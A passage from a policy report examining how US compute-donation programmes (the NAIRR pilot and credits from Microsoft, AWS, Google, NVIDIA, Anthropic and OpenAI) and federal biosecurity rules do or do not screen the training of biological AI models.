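The rule on open results makes it harder to keep a risky model private. In the first call, the NAIRR Pilot told researchers who expected commercially valuable results to deal directly with a computing provider that could accommodate them. It offered no similar option for results that would be dangerous to publish. The pilot might have granted an exception on request, but a team that discovered a problem late in training would have had no written rule to rely on.

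The application instructions also don't require teams to get the pilot's approval before they release a model, which CZI did require. In 2024, teams were to send updates of about two paragraphs after one month and three months, and then a three-page final report. The pilot could learn of a major change of direction from these reports if the team mentioned it. The pilot still requires progress reports, but a final report may arrive after the team has put its model's weights online.

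Individual providers may do more than the pilot does. In 2024 the pilot left privacy and security arrangements to each provider, so a project on a Texas supercomputer and one on Microsoft's cloud could face different rules. A provider could refuse or stop a biology project under its own terms, even without a general pilot policy on the subject. The pilot's documents do not describe a provider doing this.

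### What companies contribute through the pilot

Microsoft has offered $20 million in credits for Azure, its cloud service. Microsoft Research's *National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (2025) describes two main kinds of machine. For large projects, Microsoft offers A100 GPUs with fast connections between them, and prefers teams that can start immediately and keep the GPUs fully busy. Smaller projects can use single machines with up to four A100s or two H100s, and can request several to run separate jobs in parallel. Researchers can also use the health and life-science models in Azure's catalogue, or apply to collaborate with Microsoft's scientists.

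Microsoft's eligibility rules for the pilot cover the type of institution and whether it is in the United States. They don't mention biosecurity, though customers must also accept Azure's ordinary terms. The San Diego Supercomputer Center helped manage these credits in 2024 through a service called CloudBank, which researchers now use to request Azure time. The organisation that will run the permanent programme therefore has experience with both public machines and donated credits.

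In August 2025 Microsoft opened a separate call through the pilot's Deep Partnerships track, in which companies work closely with a few selected teams. The call offered up to $3.5 million in total in Azure credits for drug discovery, new materials and chip design, according to AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions* (2025). Projects were to run from October 2025 to mid-June 2026. Microsoft later named seven finalists under the heading of awards, but did not publish how much each received.

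An even split would give each team $500,000. At the $3 per GPU-hour used earlier, that would buy about 167,000 hours on an H100, or 2.4e23 FLOP at 40% of peak speed. This is more than twice the 1e23 threshold for biological sequence models in the revoked 2023 executive order. The real figure for any one model is probably much lower, because large cloud companies often charge more than $3 and several of the finalists planned to build on existing language models. Still, a donation through the pilot could be large enough to train a substantial biological AI model.

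NVIDIA contributed dedicated use of at least four of its DGX machines for at least a month, along with technical help. Each machine has eight GPUs, so a minimum grant provides 32 GPUs. Their output, listed in the earlier table, is 3.3e22 FLOP, about a third of the same threshold. Other companies contributed access to finished models. Michael and Middelkoop include a sample request for $16,000 of OpenAI's GPT-4o use over a year, to answer questions from users of a public data website. With this kind of donation, the company can see what people ask the model.

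NVIDIA's DGX offer and the offers from Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud were on pause by late September 2025 and still on pause in January 2026. Neither presentation gives a reason. In spring 2026, the pilot's website still listed Amazon and NVIDIA as partners, but not Google. Granted described NVIDIA's offer as available in September 2026 without mentioning the pause, so the offer may have resumed, or the article may have relied on an old description.

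A biologist who wanted a block of NVIDIA machines during the pause could have asked for a university supercomputer or Azure credits instead, which would have put the project under a different provider's rules. A misuse question on the pilot's own form would have applied whichever machine the biologist requested, unlike a check that existed only in one company's terms.

The pilot may soon support much larger runs. According to Granted, a newer Deep Partnership gives selected teams time on thousands of GB200 chips at the NSF Leadership-Class Computing Facility, which the Texas Advanced Computing Center leads. Even if each chip were only as fast as an H100, a thousand of them would pass 1e23 FLOP in about three days. Few teams will get that much computing time, so reading each proposal closely would take little effort, as with the CZI cluster.

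### Which biology projects received support

The pilot's website lists each project's lead researcher, institution, title, abstract and allocated resources. A full count of the biology projects would require sorting more than 800 entries and would depend heavily on what counts as biology. In the counts below, a project belongs to the life sciences if its main stated aim is to study living things or their molecules, or to diagnose, treat or track disease.

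By this rule, three of Microsoft's seven finalists and one of the three projects NVIDIA describes in detail are life-science projects, or four out of ten in total. The share across the whole pilot could be lower, because the companies chose these projects and Microsoft had set aside one of its three themes for drug discovery. Of the 12 projects featured on the pilot's website in spring 2026, only one, on planning treatment for cervical cancer, clearly fits the rule from its title.

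The table shows the four company-supported projects and the Institute for Protein Design's award from the first round.

| Project and institution | Computing | Published size | Stated aim | Trains a biological AI model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Training for Protein Diffusion, Binder Prediction, and Antibody Design (University of Washington) | Texas Advanced Computing Center | Support until October 2024; no GPU-hours | Better algorithms for predicting and designing proteins | Yes |
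| RxFM: A Multimodal Foundation Model for ALS Therapeutic Science and Drug Discovery (Massachusetts General Hospital) | Azure credits | None | Finding new drugs for ALS and new uses for old ones | Yes |
| Accelerating Neurodegeneration Discovery with Agentic AI Systems in C-BRAIN (Washington University in St. Louis) | Azure credits | None | AI tools that propose, test and criticise ideas about Alzheimer's disease | Probably not |
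| Braingents: Developing a Longitudinal Agentic AI Framework for Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Biomarkers (Stanford University) | Azure credits | None | Automatic analysis of brain scans | No, it uses medical images |
| BEACON (Boston University) | NVIDIA GPUs | None | Faster reports on disease outbreaks | No, it trains on text |

The protein project is the clearest case of a biological AI model in the group. Diffusion models learn to turn random noise into a realistic structure, step by step, and protein designers use them to design shapes not found in nature. A binder is a protein that sticks to a chosen target, such as the part of a virus that attaches to human cells. Binders have many medical uses, but a tool that can design one to block a harmful process might also help someone block a useful process.

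Rohith Krishna, a graduate student in David Baker's laboratory, presented the project at the White House when the first 35 awards came out. The University of Washington received three of those 35 awards, more than any other organisation. In its announcement, the Institute for Protein Design mentioned hosting what it called the first AI safety summit in its field, and said it intended to keep releasing its most powerful systems for free. The institute had clearly thought about safety by then, whether or not the NAIRR reviewers asked about it.

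RxFM is a model for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. The team planned to train it on measurements of genes, single cells and metabolism, together with clinical records and data on how cells respond to drugs. They would use it to search for treatments that reverse the signs of disease. According to Microsoft Research, researchers could also use the model for diseases whose biology is poorly understood. This wider range of uses makes the model more useful but also harder for a reviewer to assess from its use in ALS alone.

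The C-BRAIN project's public summary describes three tools for Alzheimer's research, which are meant to generate hypotheses, test them against data and criticise the results as a peer reviewer would. Human experts check the output at each stage, which should help to catch scientific mistakes. The summary doesn't cover what would happen if someone used the tools to work on a harmful question.

BEACON, at Boston University, helps defend against biological threats by using a language model to identify disease outbreaks from news, social media and expert reports. Ioannis Paschalidis, who directs the university's Hariri Institute for Computing, told NVIDIA that a report now takes about two minutes instead of several hours. The training documents cover pathogens that could cause epidemics, so a keyword search for dangerous biology would flag this project before most others. A reviewer who read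 the proposal would probably have few concerns, since summarising outbreaks is very different from designing a virus.

Keywords could also miss projects. Another of NVIDIA's examples, a family of molecular models called MIST from the University of Michigan, falls outside the life-science count because its stated purpose is to find materials for storing energy. But the team further trained the models to predict more than 400 molecular properties, in fields including physiology. Someone checking for misuse would want to know whether those properties included toxicity.

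The Michigan team also used more than one source of computing, with a cluster of 40 NVIDIA GPUs through the pilot and 200,000 GPU-hours on Polaris, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory. If the 40 GPUs ran for a month, they supplied about 29,000 GPU-hours, roughly an eighth of the total. A reviewer who looked only at the NVIDIA grant would have badly underestimated how much training the team could do.

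## What cloud and vendor credit programmes check

Biologists can also get computing directly from companies, without applying to the NAIRR pilot. Amazon, Google and NVIDIA give researchers cloud credits or time on AI chips, and NIH has negotiated discounts on commercial clouds for the scientists it funds. None of these programmes appears to ask applicants whether their model could help someone cause biological harm. Anthropic does put applications for its science credits through a biosecurity assessment, but those credits pay for the use of its Claude language models and can't be used to rent GPUs for training a biological AI model.

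### Checks before an award and rules on use

A company that gives away computing can read a proposal and refuse it. It can also accept the project and rely on its acceptable-use policy, which lists what customers must not do with its services. The policy applies to grant recipients as well as paying customers, but the company normally enforces it only once it suspects a violation.

The delay matters because a team can train a small model in days and copy the weights to another machine as soon as the run ends. If the company closes the account a week later, the team still has the model. An acceptable-use policy may still deter some people, and it gives the company contractual grounds to stop a run if somebody reports it in time.

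### Amazon's and Google's research credits

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gives credits to full-time faculty, research staff and graduate students at accredited research institutions. Students can receive up to $5,000. AWS sets no limit for faculty and staff and does not publish a typical award size. Applicants can be anywhere except greater China and must use an email address from their institution.

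AWS intends the credits for finite projects, such as testing whether a piece of research runs well on its cloud or building a tool that other scientists can use. It won't fund a laboratory's ongoing research. Recipients can spend the credits only on machines rented on demand or on "spot" machines, spare capacity that AWS can take back at short notice. A team could train a model on spot machines, but it would have to save its progress often.

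In its 2024 *Application Details*, AWS asked researchers about any plans to use AWS after the grant, the AWS employees they had been in contact with, and the AWS public datasets they would use. A reviewer could learn something about a biological AI model from the answer about datasets, but not if the team brought its own data. According to AWS's *Proposal review process*, reviewers focus on whether others could reuse the results and whether the project shows that AWS works well for research, and an openly released model of viral evolution might do well on both criteria.

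The AWS acceptable-use policy, last updated in July 2021, forbids customers to use its services "to threaten, incite, promote, or actively encourage violence, terrorism, or other serious harm". It also forbids illegal activity, so someone who trained a model to make a biological weapon would almost certainly violate it. But a scientist who trained the same model for vaccine research and published the weights probably would not, since she would not be encouraging anyone to do harm. The policy covers what customers intend and promote, while dual-use screening also has to consider what others could do with the finished model.

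AWS's separate AI policy, from January 2025, mentions weapons once, barring customers from using its AI services "to perform a lethal function in a weapon without human authorization or control". This clause is about autonomous weapons and would not normally cover a model that designs proteins. Customers also agree to explain their intended uses if AWS asks, so its staff could question a biology team at any time. The policy covers AWS's AI and machine-learning services, so it is unclear whether this requirement applies to a researcher who only rents a GPU.

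Google's credits are smaller. Faculty and postdoctoral researchers can receive one award of up to $5,000, and PhD students up to $1,000 a year, according to Google's *Application guidelines*. At $3 per GPU-hour, $5,000 would rent eight H100s for about nine days. Running at 40% of peak speed, they would perform 2.4e21 FLOP, roughly a fortieth of the 1e23 threshold in the revoked 2023 executive order.

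Applicants send Google a research proposal and an estimate of their costs, and Google usually decides within six to eight weeks. Its staff may contact an applicant to discuss the project. The staff therefore have the information and the opportunity to ask about misuse, but the guidelines don't tell applicants to address it.

Google's *Terms of Service for Teaching, Learning, and Research credit programs* limit research credits to "the project described in this application form". A researcher who received credits to study human cells and then used them to train a model on viral genomes might break the agreement, even if the new project was legal. Google also forbids recipients to mine cryptocurrency with the credits without its prior written consent. It could similarly require consent before recipients train models on sensitive pathogen data, without banning the research.

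Google's general cloud policy has no clause on biology. It forbids customers to engage in or promote illegal activity, including "terrorism or violence that can cause death, serious harm, or injury". It also bans distributing computer viruses. Its one clause about weapons applies only to customers of Google's mapping service. Biohub's policy, by contrast, names biological weapons and sequences of concern.

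### Free chips through Google's TPU Research Cloud

The company also runs the *TPU Research Cloud*, which gives researchers free access to a cluster of more than 1,000 of Google's AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). Anyone can sign up, and Google invites the people it approves. The programme's *FAQ* says participants can start using their temporary allowance within minutes of accepting, though they still have to pay for storage and a small ordinary machine to control the chips.

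Google doesn't publish the usual size of an allowance. The programme gives access to chips rather than a fixed sum of money, so it could probably support much larger training runs than the $5,000 credits.

Participants must agree to follow Google's AI Principles, the company's general commitments on responsible AI. This promise is broader than any in the terms for research credits, but it leaves researchers to decide whether a particular biology project complies. Google does not describe a step where participants explain how their work fits the principles or a specialist checks it.

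They must also share their results through papers, open code, blog posts or other means. A team that became worried about its model could therefore publish a description and keep the weights private, whereas CZI's grantees would have needed an exception to do that.

### NVIDIA's academic grants

NVIDIA's *Call for Proposals*, from March 2026, offered up to 30,000 H100 GPU-hours, on at most eight GPUs at a time. The hours expired after six months, and a team running all eight GPUs continuously would use them up in just over five. A full grant provides about 4.3e22 FLOP, just under half the 1e23 FLOP threshold, and would cost $90,000 at $3 per GPU-hour. Only full-time faculty at institutions that award research doctorates could apply, and each could win only one award a year.

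NVIDIA's programme covers many fields and explicitly encourages biology. Vanderbilt University's *NVIDIA Academic Grant Program* describes a simulation and modelling track that includes the life sciences and cell simulations. Projects in that track must use NVIDIA technology, and one option is BioNeMo, the company's software for building biological AI models.

NVIDIA's *Proposal Template* covers data in more detail than Google's guidelines do. Applicants give the type and size of their dataset, whether they collected it themselves, where they store it and whether it is confidential. They also give the approximate number of parameters in any model they plan to build. A reviewer could easily tell from these answers that a team wanted to train a large genome model. However, a biologist could truthfully enter "genomic sequences" as the data type without saying which species they came from.

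The template has no question about misuse. Both the template and the call tell applicants to review separate programme terms, which might ban harmful biology. NVIDIA's stated reasons for declining proposals include missing details, a poor fit with the topic and a lack of experience with its technology. The list ends with "etc.", so NVIDIA could also decline a proposal because it seemed dangerous.

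Some researchers could ask NVIDIA for up to eight workstation or server GPUs instead of cloud time. NVIDIA ships the equipment to the lead scientist, and the university then operates it. Unlike a cloud company, NVIDIA could not pause a worrying run on those machines, so its best chance to intervene is at the proposal stage.

By August 2026, NVIDIA had stopped accepting new applications. Vanderbilt still listed a deadline of 1 October, which probably came from the programme's usual quarterly schedule.

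### NIH's STRIDES discounts

STRIDES is different because researchers still pay for their computing. NIH's *About STRIDES* describes agreements with Google and AWS from 2018 and with Microsoft from 2021 that give scientists with an active NIH award discounts on commercial clouds. Baylor University lists a 12% discount on most AWS products and 17% on AWS's main storage service. The 12% discount lets a laboratory with a fixed budget buy about 14% more computing.

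To join NIH's STRIDES programme, researchers choose a cloud company and email either Microsoft or the reseller that handles AWS or Google accounts, according to NIH's *Enrollment*. Universities may add their own steps. UW–Madison's *NIH STRIDES Program Offerings* (2021) asks for the grant's name and number, a short description and the name of the NIH official in charge of the grant. At NYU, lead researchers must confirm that the discounted services "exclusively support NIH-funded research activities".

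The STRIDES steps establish who is paying for the research but don't assess what it could do. NIH will already have reviewed the project when it awarded the grant, so it would be wasteful to repeat a full biosecurity review just to approve a discount. But a laboratory may decide to train a model only after winning its grant, and nothing in the steps would prompt anyone to look at the project again.

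### What the cloud company can see during training

A cloud company can measure a training run from outside but normally can't see the code or data. Billing records add a little more information. Under STRIDES, usage reports separate one project from another, and Google's reseller sets budgets and alerts based on each customer's available funds, according to NIH's *FAQs*. These tools would quickly show that a project was spending ten times more than planned, but not that it had switched from human cells to viral genomes.

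Under AWS's shared responsibility model, AWS protects the infrastructure and customers are responsible for their data. Google encrypts customers' data by default, in storage and in transit. The data must usually be readable inside the machine during training, so encryption doesn't make inspection impossible. But routine inspection would go against the privacy that hospitals, drug companies and universities expect for confidential data in the cloud.

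Staff sometimes learn more when a customer asks for help. AWS offers voluntary reviews of a customer's system, for which the customer supplies diagrams and a written description of the application. The reviews cover topics such as cost and reliability, though an engineer who noticed something alarming could presumably report it. A cloud company might also notice when a customer reads a public dataset that the company hosts. Google's include collections on COVID-19 and genomics. Thousands of scientists have good reasons to use such data, so reading it would be weak evidence of misuse.

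Hosted models are easier to monitor than rented chips. Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes how Google detects customers suspected of violating its policies when they use its generative AI services. Google can't use this method on someone training a new model on rented chips, because that person sends no prompts to a Google model.

### Anthropic's biosecurity assessment

Anthropic launched its AI for Science programme in spring 2025 with a particular focus on biology. Researchers at universities and non-profit institutions can receive up to $20,000 in credits over six months. Anthropic reviews applications monthly, assessing their scientific merit, likely impact and whether Claude would be useful for the proposed work.

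The official rules, which Anthropic last updated on 25 August 2026, add that "applications will also undergo a biosecurity assessment" to make sure that a project doesn't raise concerns about speeding up harmful uses. This is dual-use screening in the full sense, because it happens before the award, applies to every application and specifically addresses biological harm.

Anthropic's help page seems to set a stricter standard, under which proposed research "could not enable harmful applications". Taken literally, this would exclude a lot of ordinary medical research, so Anthropic's reviewers presumably use some judgement in applying it.

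Anthropic has made the rule public, but outsiders can't tell how strictly it applies the rule because it doesn't explain who carries out the assessment, what would lead to a refusal or how often it refuses applicants. When it launched the programme, it said its reviewers would include experts in relevant fields, but did not mention biosecurity specialists. It also doesn't send individual responses to unsuccessful applicants, so a researcher who failed the assessment might assume that the science wasn't good enough.

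A rejected applicant can still open an ordinary account and pay to use Claude, so Anthropic also needs rules on use. Its Usage Policy applies to grant recipients too, and its staff take action when an organisation's prompts violate the policy too often. These rules also help when the head of a large research programme shares credits with colleagues whom Anthropic may not have considered when it approved the application.

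### Why Claude credits are different from GPU time

Anthropic's credits let recipients send text or data to Claude and get answers back. They provide no GPU-hours, whereas $20,000 in cloud credits would buy about 6,700, as calculated earlier. The programme also doesn't cover fine-tuning (further training an existing model on new data), so a biologist can't use the credits to train a model on viral genomes and take away the weights.

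Free Claude credits can indirectly support the training of a biological AI model. A scientist might use them to have Claude write the training code, then run it on a university cluster or on Google's free TPUs. Anthropic's biosecurity assessment could catch a dangerous project if the application mentioned this plan. If the scientist thought of it later, Anthropic might still notice it from the prompts, but it would have no control over the machines doing the training.

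The difference between the products may partly explain why Anthropic screens applicants and cloud companies don't appear to. Claude can answer questions about biology, so it could itself give harmful help. Anthropic's programme also attracts mostly scientists, many of them biologists, whereas AWS advertises its research credits with examples from archaeology and radio astronomy. But AWS also cites a Penn State service that scientists have used to design more than 50,000 synthetic DNA sequences. AWS could limit questions about misuse to applications that involve biology, so that applicants in other fields wouldn't have to answer them.

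In July 2026, Anthropic (2026) offered larger grants of up to $50,000 in credits over six months for work on rare genetic diseases. The grants had two tracks, one for basic research and one for scientists and young biotechnology companies trying to speed up drug development. Anthropic's examples include finding mechanisms that different diseases share and drafting documents for regulators. Few of these projects would involve pathogens, but some would involve gene therapies and other technology that a reviewer might want to understand.

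Under the rare-disease call, projects likely to trigger Anthropic's biology classifiers may qualify for an exemption. These automated filters for potentially dangerous biology can also hinder legitimate research. Careful review matters more than usual for these projects, because approval could give them both free credits and fewer automatic restrictions.

The call announcement doesn't mention the biosecurity assessment. The grants belong to the AI for Science programme, so the programme's rules should apply, but the current version of those rules dates from about three weeks after applications closed on 2 August.

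### Comparable rules at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI asks about biosecurity in at least one programme that offers free access to a model. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* (Buntz, 2026) describes sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model that OpenAI doesn't offer to everyone. The programme supports defensive work, such as detecting outbreaks and developing treatments.

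The application form for OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* has a section called "Responsible Use & Biosecurity", with room for two answers of up to 2,500 characters each, and another section on security and access controls. These questions are useful even when applicants mean well, because they may have to work with dangerous information to defend against it. None of the GPU programmes described above has a comparable section in its published application materials.

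OpenAI also checks organisations that want fewer restrictions on biology in its main models, though this arrangement provides access and no free credits. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* limits customers to approved uses and requires them to report any material change in the information they gave OpenAI, and to report suspected misuse within 24 hours. A cloud company could put similar conditions on grants of GPU time. It would then learn about new datasets without inspecting researchers' files, provided the researchers reported them honestly.

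For a similar special-access programme, OpenAI considers an institution's planned work and its biosafety and security controls. Approved users can get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still blocks help with weapons and monitors use.

OpenAI's older credit programme has no stated biosecurity check. It offers up to $1,000 in credits for research on AI safety and AI's effects on society, and recipients must follow OpenAI's ordinary usage policies. Since these projects are mostly about AI itself, a question about biology would seldom be relevant. In 2026 OpenAI also began offering academics free access to ChatGPT, as part of a plan to put $250 million into outside research through 2027, according to R&D World.

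Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* also invites academics to apply for free credits to use its Gemini models. Google can withdraw the credits at its discretion, which gives it a way to respond to misuse, but it doesn't appear to have published a biosecurity assessment like Anthropic's.

The closest Google came to checking projects before an award was in the *Google.org Impact Challenge*, a $30 million competition run by Google.org, its philanthropic arm. The competition supported AI projects in health, the life sciences and other fields, and successful teams could also receive cloud credits. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026), the criteria included developing AI in line with Google's Responsible AI Principles. A reviewer could have rejected a dangerous biology project on this basis, but the criterion doesn't mention biological harm, so a team could have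 read it as a question about privacy or bias.

### The programmes compared

In the table, "none found" means the published programme materials contain no such question or check. Staff may still raise the subject in private.

| Programme | Published size | What it buys | Misuse check before award | Ban on misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS research credits | Up to $5,000 for students; no cap for faculty and staff | Computing, including training | None found | General ban on encouraging violence, terrorism or serious harm |
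| Google research credits | Up to $5,000, or $1,000 a year for PhD students | Computing, including training | None found | General ban on illegal activity, terrorism and violence |
| Google's TPU Research Cloud | None | Training | None found, but users promise to follow Google's AI Principles | Google's general terms |
| NVIDIA academic grants (closed by August 2026) | Up to 30,000 H100-hours | Training | None found | None in the call; separate terms apply |
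| NIH STRIDES | 12% off most AWS products | Discounted computing, including training | None found; NIH funding required | The cloud company's general terms |
| Anthropic's AI for Science | Up to $20,000, or $50,000 for rare diseases | Use of Claude | Yes, a biosecurity assessment | Usage Policy, with monitoring of prompts |
| OpenAI's Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 | Use of OpenAI's models | None found | General ban on harming oneself or others |
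| OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense Program | None | Use of GPT-Rosalind | Yes, a biosecurity section on the form | OpenAI's usage policies |

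## What US research rules require of people who train biology models

An applicant's university might have to ask about misuse even if the donor doesn't. Most academic biologists work at institutions that receive federal research money, which comes with biosecurity conditions, but these mainly cover laboratory work on dangerous pathogens and toxins. A 2024 policy encouraged but did not require universities to review some computational models. Its July 2026 replacement bans purely computational research only if a foreign "entity of concern" takes part. For about 15 months, an executive order also required companies to report large biological AI models to the government, but not to get permission before training them.

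### The 2024 policy on dual-use research

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* combined three older sets of rules. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued it in May 2024 and gave universities a year to prepare. Category 1 covered certain risky experiments on listed agents and toxins. Category 2 covered work likely to create, use or transfer a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, such as a virus altered to spread more easily or escape existing immunity.

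A scientist planning either kind of research had to go through a university committee, which weighed the risks and benefits and helped write a plan to reduce the risks. The federal agency then did its own review. For Category 2, the reviewers included experts in biosecurity, ethics and national security, and they had to be satisfied that no safer method could answer the same question equally well. A team that only trained an AI model would not normally have gone through this dual-use screening.

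Section 6.2.2 gave separate, voluntary guidance on computational research. It encouraged universities to oversee work that could produce models "directly enabling the design of" a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, or a new biological agent or toxin. Reviewers were to consider whether the research should go ahead and, where appropriate, how to share its results and datasets responsibly.

The advice applied regardless of who paid, so a university that followed it could have checked a project on donated GPUs before training began. But there was no penalty for ignoring it. Reviewers could also disagree about what "directly" meant. A general protein model might need further training before it could design anything dangerous, so a reviewer could reasonably have decided that the guidance didn't cover it.

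### How the 2025 order led to a new policy

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. The order called for OSTP to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, and it suspended federal funding for research that might make pathogens more dangerous.

NIH told its grantees the following month how it would apply the order. According to the University of Maine, NIH would end its support for research covered by the order if it took place in countries of concern or lacked adequate oversight, and suspend the rest. The policy included unfunded collaborations, so a project could be affected even if it received no NIH money. But NIH defined the research as work that makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible. Training a model on viral genomes probably didn't count, because it doesn't involve handling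 or altering a virus.

The replacement came almost 11 months after the order's deadline. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) carries the date 20 July, though officials released it on 28 July. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which it defines by seven outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful
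- weakening immunity or a vaccine against it
- helping it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

The research must also be capable of causing serious harm to society. If a project only might produce one of these outcomes, an independent federal body must review it before an agency can fund it. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that this approach looks at the possible consequences of research, whereas the older rules relied on a limited list of pathogens. The change should help with AI-designed organisms, since a new virus would not be on such a list.

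### How the new policy treats AI models

Purely computational research "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern". The exemption covers developing models and software, and using them to design new forms of biological agents. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to create or modify an agent in a way that meets the policy's definitions.

For example, the policy would not forbid a team from training a model on donated GPUs to predict which mutations help influenza spread. If the team then proposed to make a virus with those mutations, it would need to consider whether the laboratory work was eligible for federal money. By then, the team would already have the model and might have published its weights.

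The exception for entities of concern depends on a project's partners rather than the model's abilities. It covers research in a country of concern, or research outside the United States by a listed institution or person. The government is supposed to publish the list. *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research* (West and Bohn, 2025) lists the countries under NIH's version of the 2024 rules as North Korea, Iran, Russia, China, Cuba, Syria and Venezuela. A harmless cell model trained with a partner in one of these countries could therefore lose federal funding, while a much riskier model trained entirely in the United States would not.

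The 2026 policy also drops the earlier encouragement to review models that could directly enable the design of a dangerous agent. Instead, OSTP will bring together officials from several agencies to monitor advances in AI and biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes this group as an oversight body, but it has no role under the policy in approving individual projects. The group might eventually recommend rules for models.

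The policy can also be read more strictly. Universities that receive federal life-science money must check all their life-science research against the policy's definitions, including research funded by others. The U.S. Government counts bioinformatics as life science and tells researchers to consider "informational" risks as well as biological ones. A cautious university could use these provisions to examine a model trained on CZI's cluster. But the definitions cover only "research with a biological agent", so a reviewer could end the examination after finding that the team planned no laboratory work.

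| Project at a federally funded university | 2024 policy | July 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model on donated GPUs, with no laboratory work | Voluntary review if the model could directly enable the design of a dangerous agent | Comparison with the definitions; no ban |
| The same work by a listed institution abroad | The same voluntary review | No federal funding |
| Making a more dangerous virus that the model designed | Mandatory review if the work falls in Category 1 or 2 | No federal funding if it meets the definition; independent review if it might |
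| The same laboratory work with private money | University oversight, where the funding agency can require it | Annual report to a federal agency; no general ban |

### Whether donated computing counts

The policy defines an award as "the provision of funds" by a federal agency. GPU time from a foundation is neither money nor from a federal agency, so accepting it would not by itself make a project subject to federal review.

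It is less clear whether the policy covers the NAIRR pilot. Agencies that "conduct, fund, or support" life-science research must follow the policy, which seems to include NSF. But scientists make written declarations about dangerous research when they apply for federal funds, and applicants to the pilot request computer time rather than money. NSF could settle the question in its guidance by requiring the same declaration from biologists who apply to the pilot.

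Federal agencies may still learn about donated computing. Researchers on federal grants must disclose outside support for their work, including "material and in-kind support", according to a footnote in the policy. A year's use of 96 of CZI's GPUs would probably qualify. The disclosure would alert a grant officer to a large training project, but the policy doesn't require the scientist to describe what the model will be able to do.

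### Penalties and missing guidance

A scientist who discovers that a project may involve prohibited research must stop the work immediately and tell the university and the federal agency within 24 hours. Both the scientist and the university can lose their current funding, and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years, for failing to recognise or report such research. Compliance is also tied to payment under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government.

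The independent review body can audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which scientists state that their work is not dangerous gain-of-function research. An audit could catch a biology team that described a project as purely computational while planning to make the organisms its model designed. A team that only trained a model should pass, because its declaration would be correct.

Universities need more detailed instructions before much of this can work. In its July notice, *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH expected guidance within 120 days, which would have been by 17 November, counting from the date on the policy. No agency appears to have published its guidance by early December. The policy gives a deadline of 120 days in one section and 180 in another, so agencies could argue that they have until mid-January.

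In the meantime, NIH is keeping potentially dangerous gain-of-function research on hold, according to its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. Scientists therefore can't use NIH money for some experiments that would test a model's predictions about pathogens, but the pause does not appear to stop them from training the model.

The policy is also unclear about which universities need a review committee. One part requires a committee where federally funded research could become dangerous gain-of-function work, while another requires one at every institution with federal life-science funding. CITI Program, which trains research staff in compliance, suggests that agencies may need to resolve this in guidance. The broader requirement would give many more universities a committee that could review AI models if it chose to.

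### What scientists think of the policy

NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, argued in July that some research is too risky to pursue and that scientists, universities and funders should all be accountable for assessing the danger. The policy's supporters can point to its independent review body and possible audits, which make it harder for an institution to approve its own risky work.

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls on pathogen research, told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thought the aim was "to put a chill on all kinds of research" related to infectious diseases. Other specialists worry that the restrictions will leave the US less prepared for outbreaks,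 according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026).

These objections are mainly about laboratory research. If Gronvall is right, the policy could also affect AI by making computational work more attractive. A biologist who can't easily get permission to alter a virus may model the changes instead. That would usually be safer, since a computer model can't leak from a laboratory, but it would move more research into the area where the policy has the fewest requirements.

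### The threshold of 1e23 operations

The federal rule that came closest to covering the training of biological AI models was in Executive Order 14110 on AI, which President Biden issued in October 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to make companies report on powerful models that could threaten national security. Until the department wrote a more detailed definition, the order used the amount of computing in training as a proxy for danger, with a threshold of 1e26 FLOP for most models and 1e23 FLOP for those trained mainly on biological sequence data.

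At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, an H100 performs about 1.4e18 FLOP an hour, so 1e23 FLOP takes roughly 70,000 GPU-hours. That would cost about $210,000 at $3 per GPU-hour.

Companies were to report planned and ongoing training, who held the model weights and how they were protected, and the results of safety tests. The government could therefore have learned about a large biological AI model before it existed, but the company would not have needed government approval to train it.

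The order also directed its reporting rule for models at "companies", so it was unclear whether a university laboratory would have had to report. A separate rule for large computing clusters covered individuals and other organisations too, but its threshold was a peak speed of 1e20 operations a second. CZI's 1,024 H100s could reach about 1e18, or 1% of the threshold, and even 10,000 of the same chips would be far below it.

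Because cloud companies can't normally see a customer's data, the rule relied on developers to report honestly. It would also have missed a team that gave an open model a small amount of further training on viral genomes. Since the rule referred to sequence data, it might not have covered the cell models that CZI wanted to support, many of which are trained on measurements of gene activity.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The July 2026 policy has no compute threshold, so training a model with more than 1e23 FLOP does not trigger any duty under it.

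### Research without federal money

The July policy relies on federal funding for enforcement. The government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States would require action by Congress. It says a group of agencies will look into rules for private work.

The rules still partly cover a privately funded project at an ordinary university. The university must have a way to identify dangerous or potentially dangerous research that has no federal support, and must report it to its main federal funder. CITI Program notes that this does not ban private work. The policy requires reports only once a year, so a report may also come too late to prevent anything.

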